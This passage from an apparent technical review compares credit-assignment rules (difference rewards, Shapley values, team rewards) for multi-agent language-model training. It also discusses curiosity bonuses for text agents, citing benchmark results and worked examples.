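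SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), uses removal to assign credit in a system where a planner hands out subtasks to workers. A worker's credit is the team's result minus the result with that worker's part masked out. The planner gets a share of its workers' average positive credit, and SHARP also rewards correct answers and valid tool calls. The worker-credit formula is a difference reward, though the paper presents it as an approximation of the Shapley value. The two differ when workers overlap. If two workers find the same decisive fact, masking either one changes nothing, so SHARP gives both zero, while their Shapley values would be one half each.

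SHARP averaged 32.6% across four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for the best competing method, which gave all agents the same reward. Most of the lead came from one benchmark, MuSiQue, where SHARP scored 50.8% and the other method 47.0%.

One direct comparison favoured difference rewards over Shapley values. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, had three GPT-5 agents discuss the diagnosis of rare diseases. The system used credit to select the most valuable remarks and condense them into notes for later cases, not to train the model. The first diagnosis on the list was right in 40% of cases with difference rewards, 35% with estimated Shapley values, and 39% when the algorithm divided the credit in proportion to a judge's scores for each remark. The right disease was in the top ten about equally often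 with all three methods.

Hu and colleagues found that the Shapley estimates were higher for remarks that built consensus than for those that settled the diagnosis. The estimates also used only a limited sample of the orders in which agents could join, so noise may explain part of the deficit. The result is about which advice to keep and is weak evidence about how to train a team.

### Paying agents for their own success

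Training agents separately can improve each agent but make the team worse. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a large body of software documentation with planted contradictions. Each group's answer was the list of all contradictory pairs that its members reported. Its F1 score combines precision (the share of reported pairs that were real) with recall (the share of real pairs that the group found).

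Agents trained on their own scores more than doubled their F1 when they worked alone. In groups, they did worse than untrained agents:

| Training | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 8 agents | Precision, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 33.3% | 19.5% | 33.9% |
| Own success | 7.7% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Team reward | 10.9% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Shapley credit | 15.9% | 58.4% | 20.1% | 49.7% |

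Reporting one more claim raises an agent's F1 score, on average, if the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 10% therefore gains by reporting anything that is more than 5% likely to be true. Combining the reports of a group lowers precision because the agents' true claims overlap more than their false ones. If four agents each report the same two real pairs and two false pairs that no other agent reports, each has a precision of 50%, but the group's precision is 20% (2 of 10).

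He and colleagues illustrate the credit rules with a simpler score, which adds 0.25 for each real pair and subtracts 0.0625 for each false one. The first member reports two real pairs, A and B. The second reports A and one false pair, and the third reports three false pairs. The group scores 0.25. The last column applies difference rewards to the same case:

| Member | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit | Difference reward |
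|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Third | −0.19 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The team reward gives the third member as much as the first. Shapley credit splits the reward for the shared find between the two members who made it, while the difference reward gives neither of them anything for it.

Shapley values are easy to compute here because the answer is a list. The algorithm can score any subset of members by dropping the other members' claims, without running the agents again. This shortcut ignores influence between members, who read each other's notes and might have reported different pairs without them. The training reward also put a quarter of its weight on the team's score and passed half of each member's positive share to the members whose messages their work built on. The test used one model of 4 billion parameters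 and 40 training steps, and with eight agents the gain in F1 over the untrained group was small.

The same study gives reason to doubt that teams like the maths pairs above are the right test. On six benchmarks where every agent saw the whole problem, three established ways of organising a team never beat a majority vote among independent copies of the model using the same number of tokens. When each agent held only some of the facts, a group whose agents passed their facts on was right 96% of the time. With the same number of tokens, the chance that at least one independent agent was right was only 65%. The planner and solver in a maths pair both see the whole problem, so C3 and CCPO have been tested mostly where cooperation is least useful.

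### What counts as new in a text?

GRPO learns nothing from groups without a success, so a curiosity bonus might help, but novelty is hard to define for text. Almost every long text is unique, so counting how often each one has appeared is as little use as it is for video-game screens. The bonus could instead measure surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its own words, but that rewards nonsense. A sentence whose words each had a probability of one half has an average surprise of 0.69, while a string of random words with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 has an average surprise of 9.2 and gets a bonus thirteen times as large. This is the noisy-television problem, except that the model can produce the noise itself whenever it likes. If the algorithm adds up the surprise instead of averaging it, longer text also gets a larger bonus.

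Giving the bonus only for correct answers would stop rewarding nonsense, but it would also stop helping agents find a first success. Counting the outcomes of actions seems more promising. Two differently worded searches that retrieve the same documents could count as one, much as Self-Credit matches them, and gibberish that retrieves nothing useful would soon stop being new. Agents that use tools could also learn to predict the tools' replies, as ICM's forward model does, and get a bonus for prediction errors, but a web page that keeps changing would then keep earning them the bonus.

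There is little evidence so far that such bonuses help language agents much. The comparison by Tan and colleagues includes EMPG, which they describe as an intrinsic reward based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next words. With the 7-billion-parameter model, EMPG beat GRPO by 0.9 points on ALFWorld and 3.2 on WebShop, while HCAPO's credit assignment gained 13.8 and 7.7. GRPO's results varied by about 4 to 5 points between runs, so the gains from EMPG may be noise. The model also often solves these tasks already, and a curiosity bonus should matter most on tasks the model almost never solves.

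In a team, a credit rule can encourage some of the exploration that a curiosity bonus would. On the contradiction task, 16 untrained agents who shared a message board reported fewer distinct pairs than 16 who worked apart, because they converged on whatever a teammate had posted first. Shapley credit splits the reward for a repeated find, so an agent gets more by looking where its teammates have not. The minimum bonus of Iqbal and Sha gives robots on a grid much the same incentive, but the robots receive the bonus before any of them has found the task's reward.
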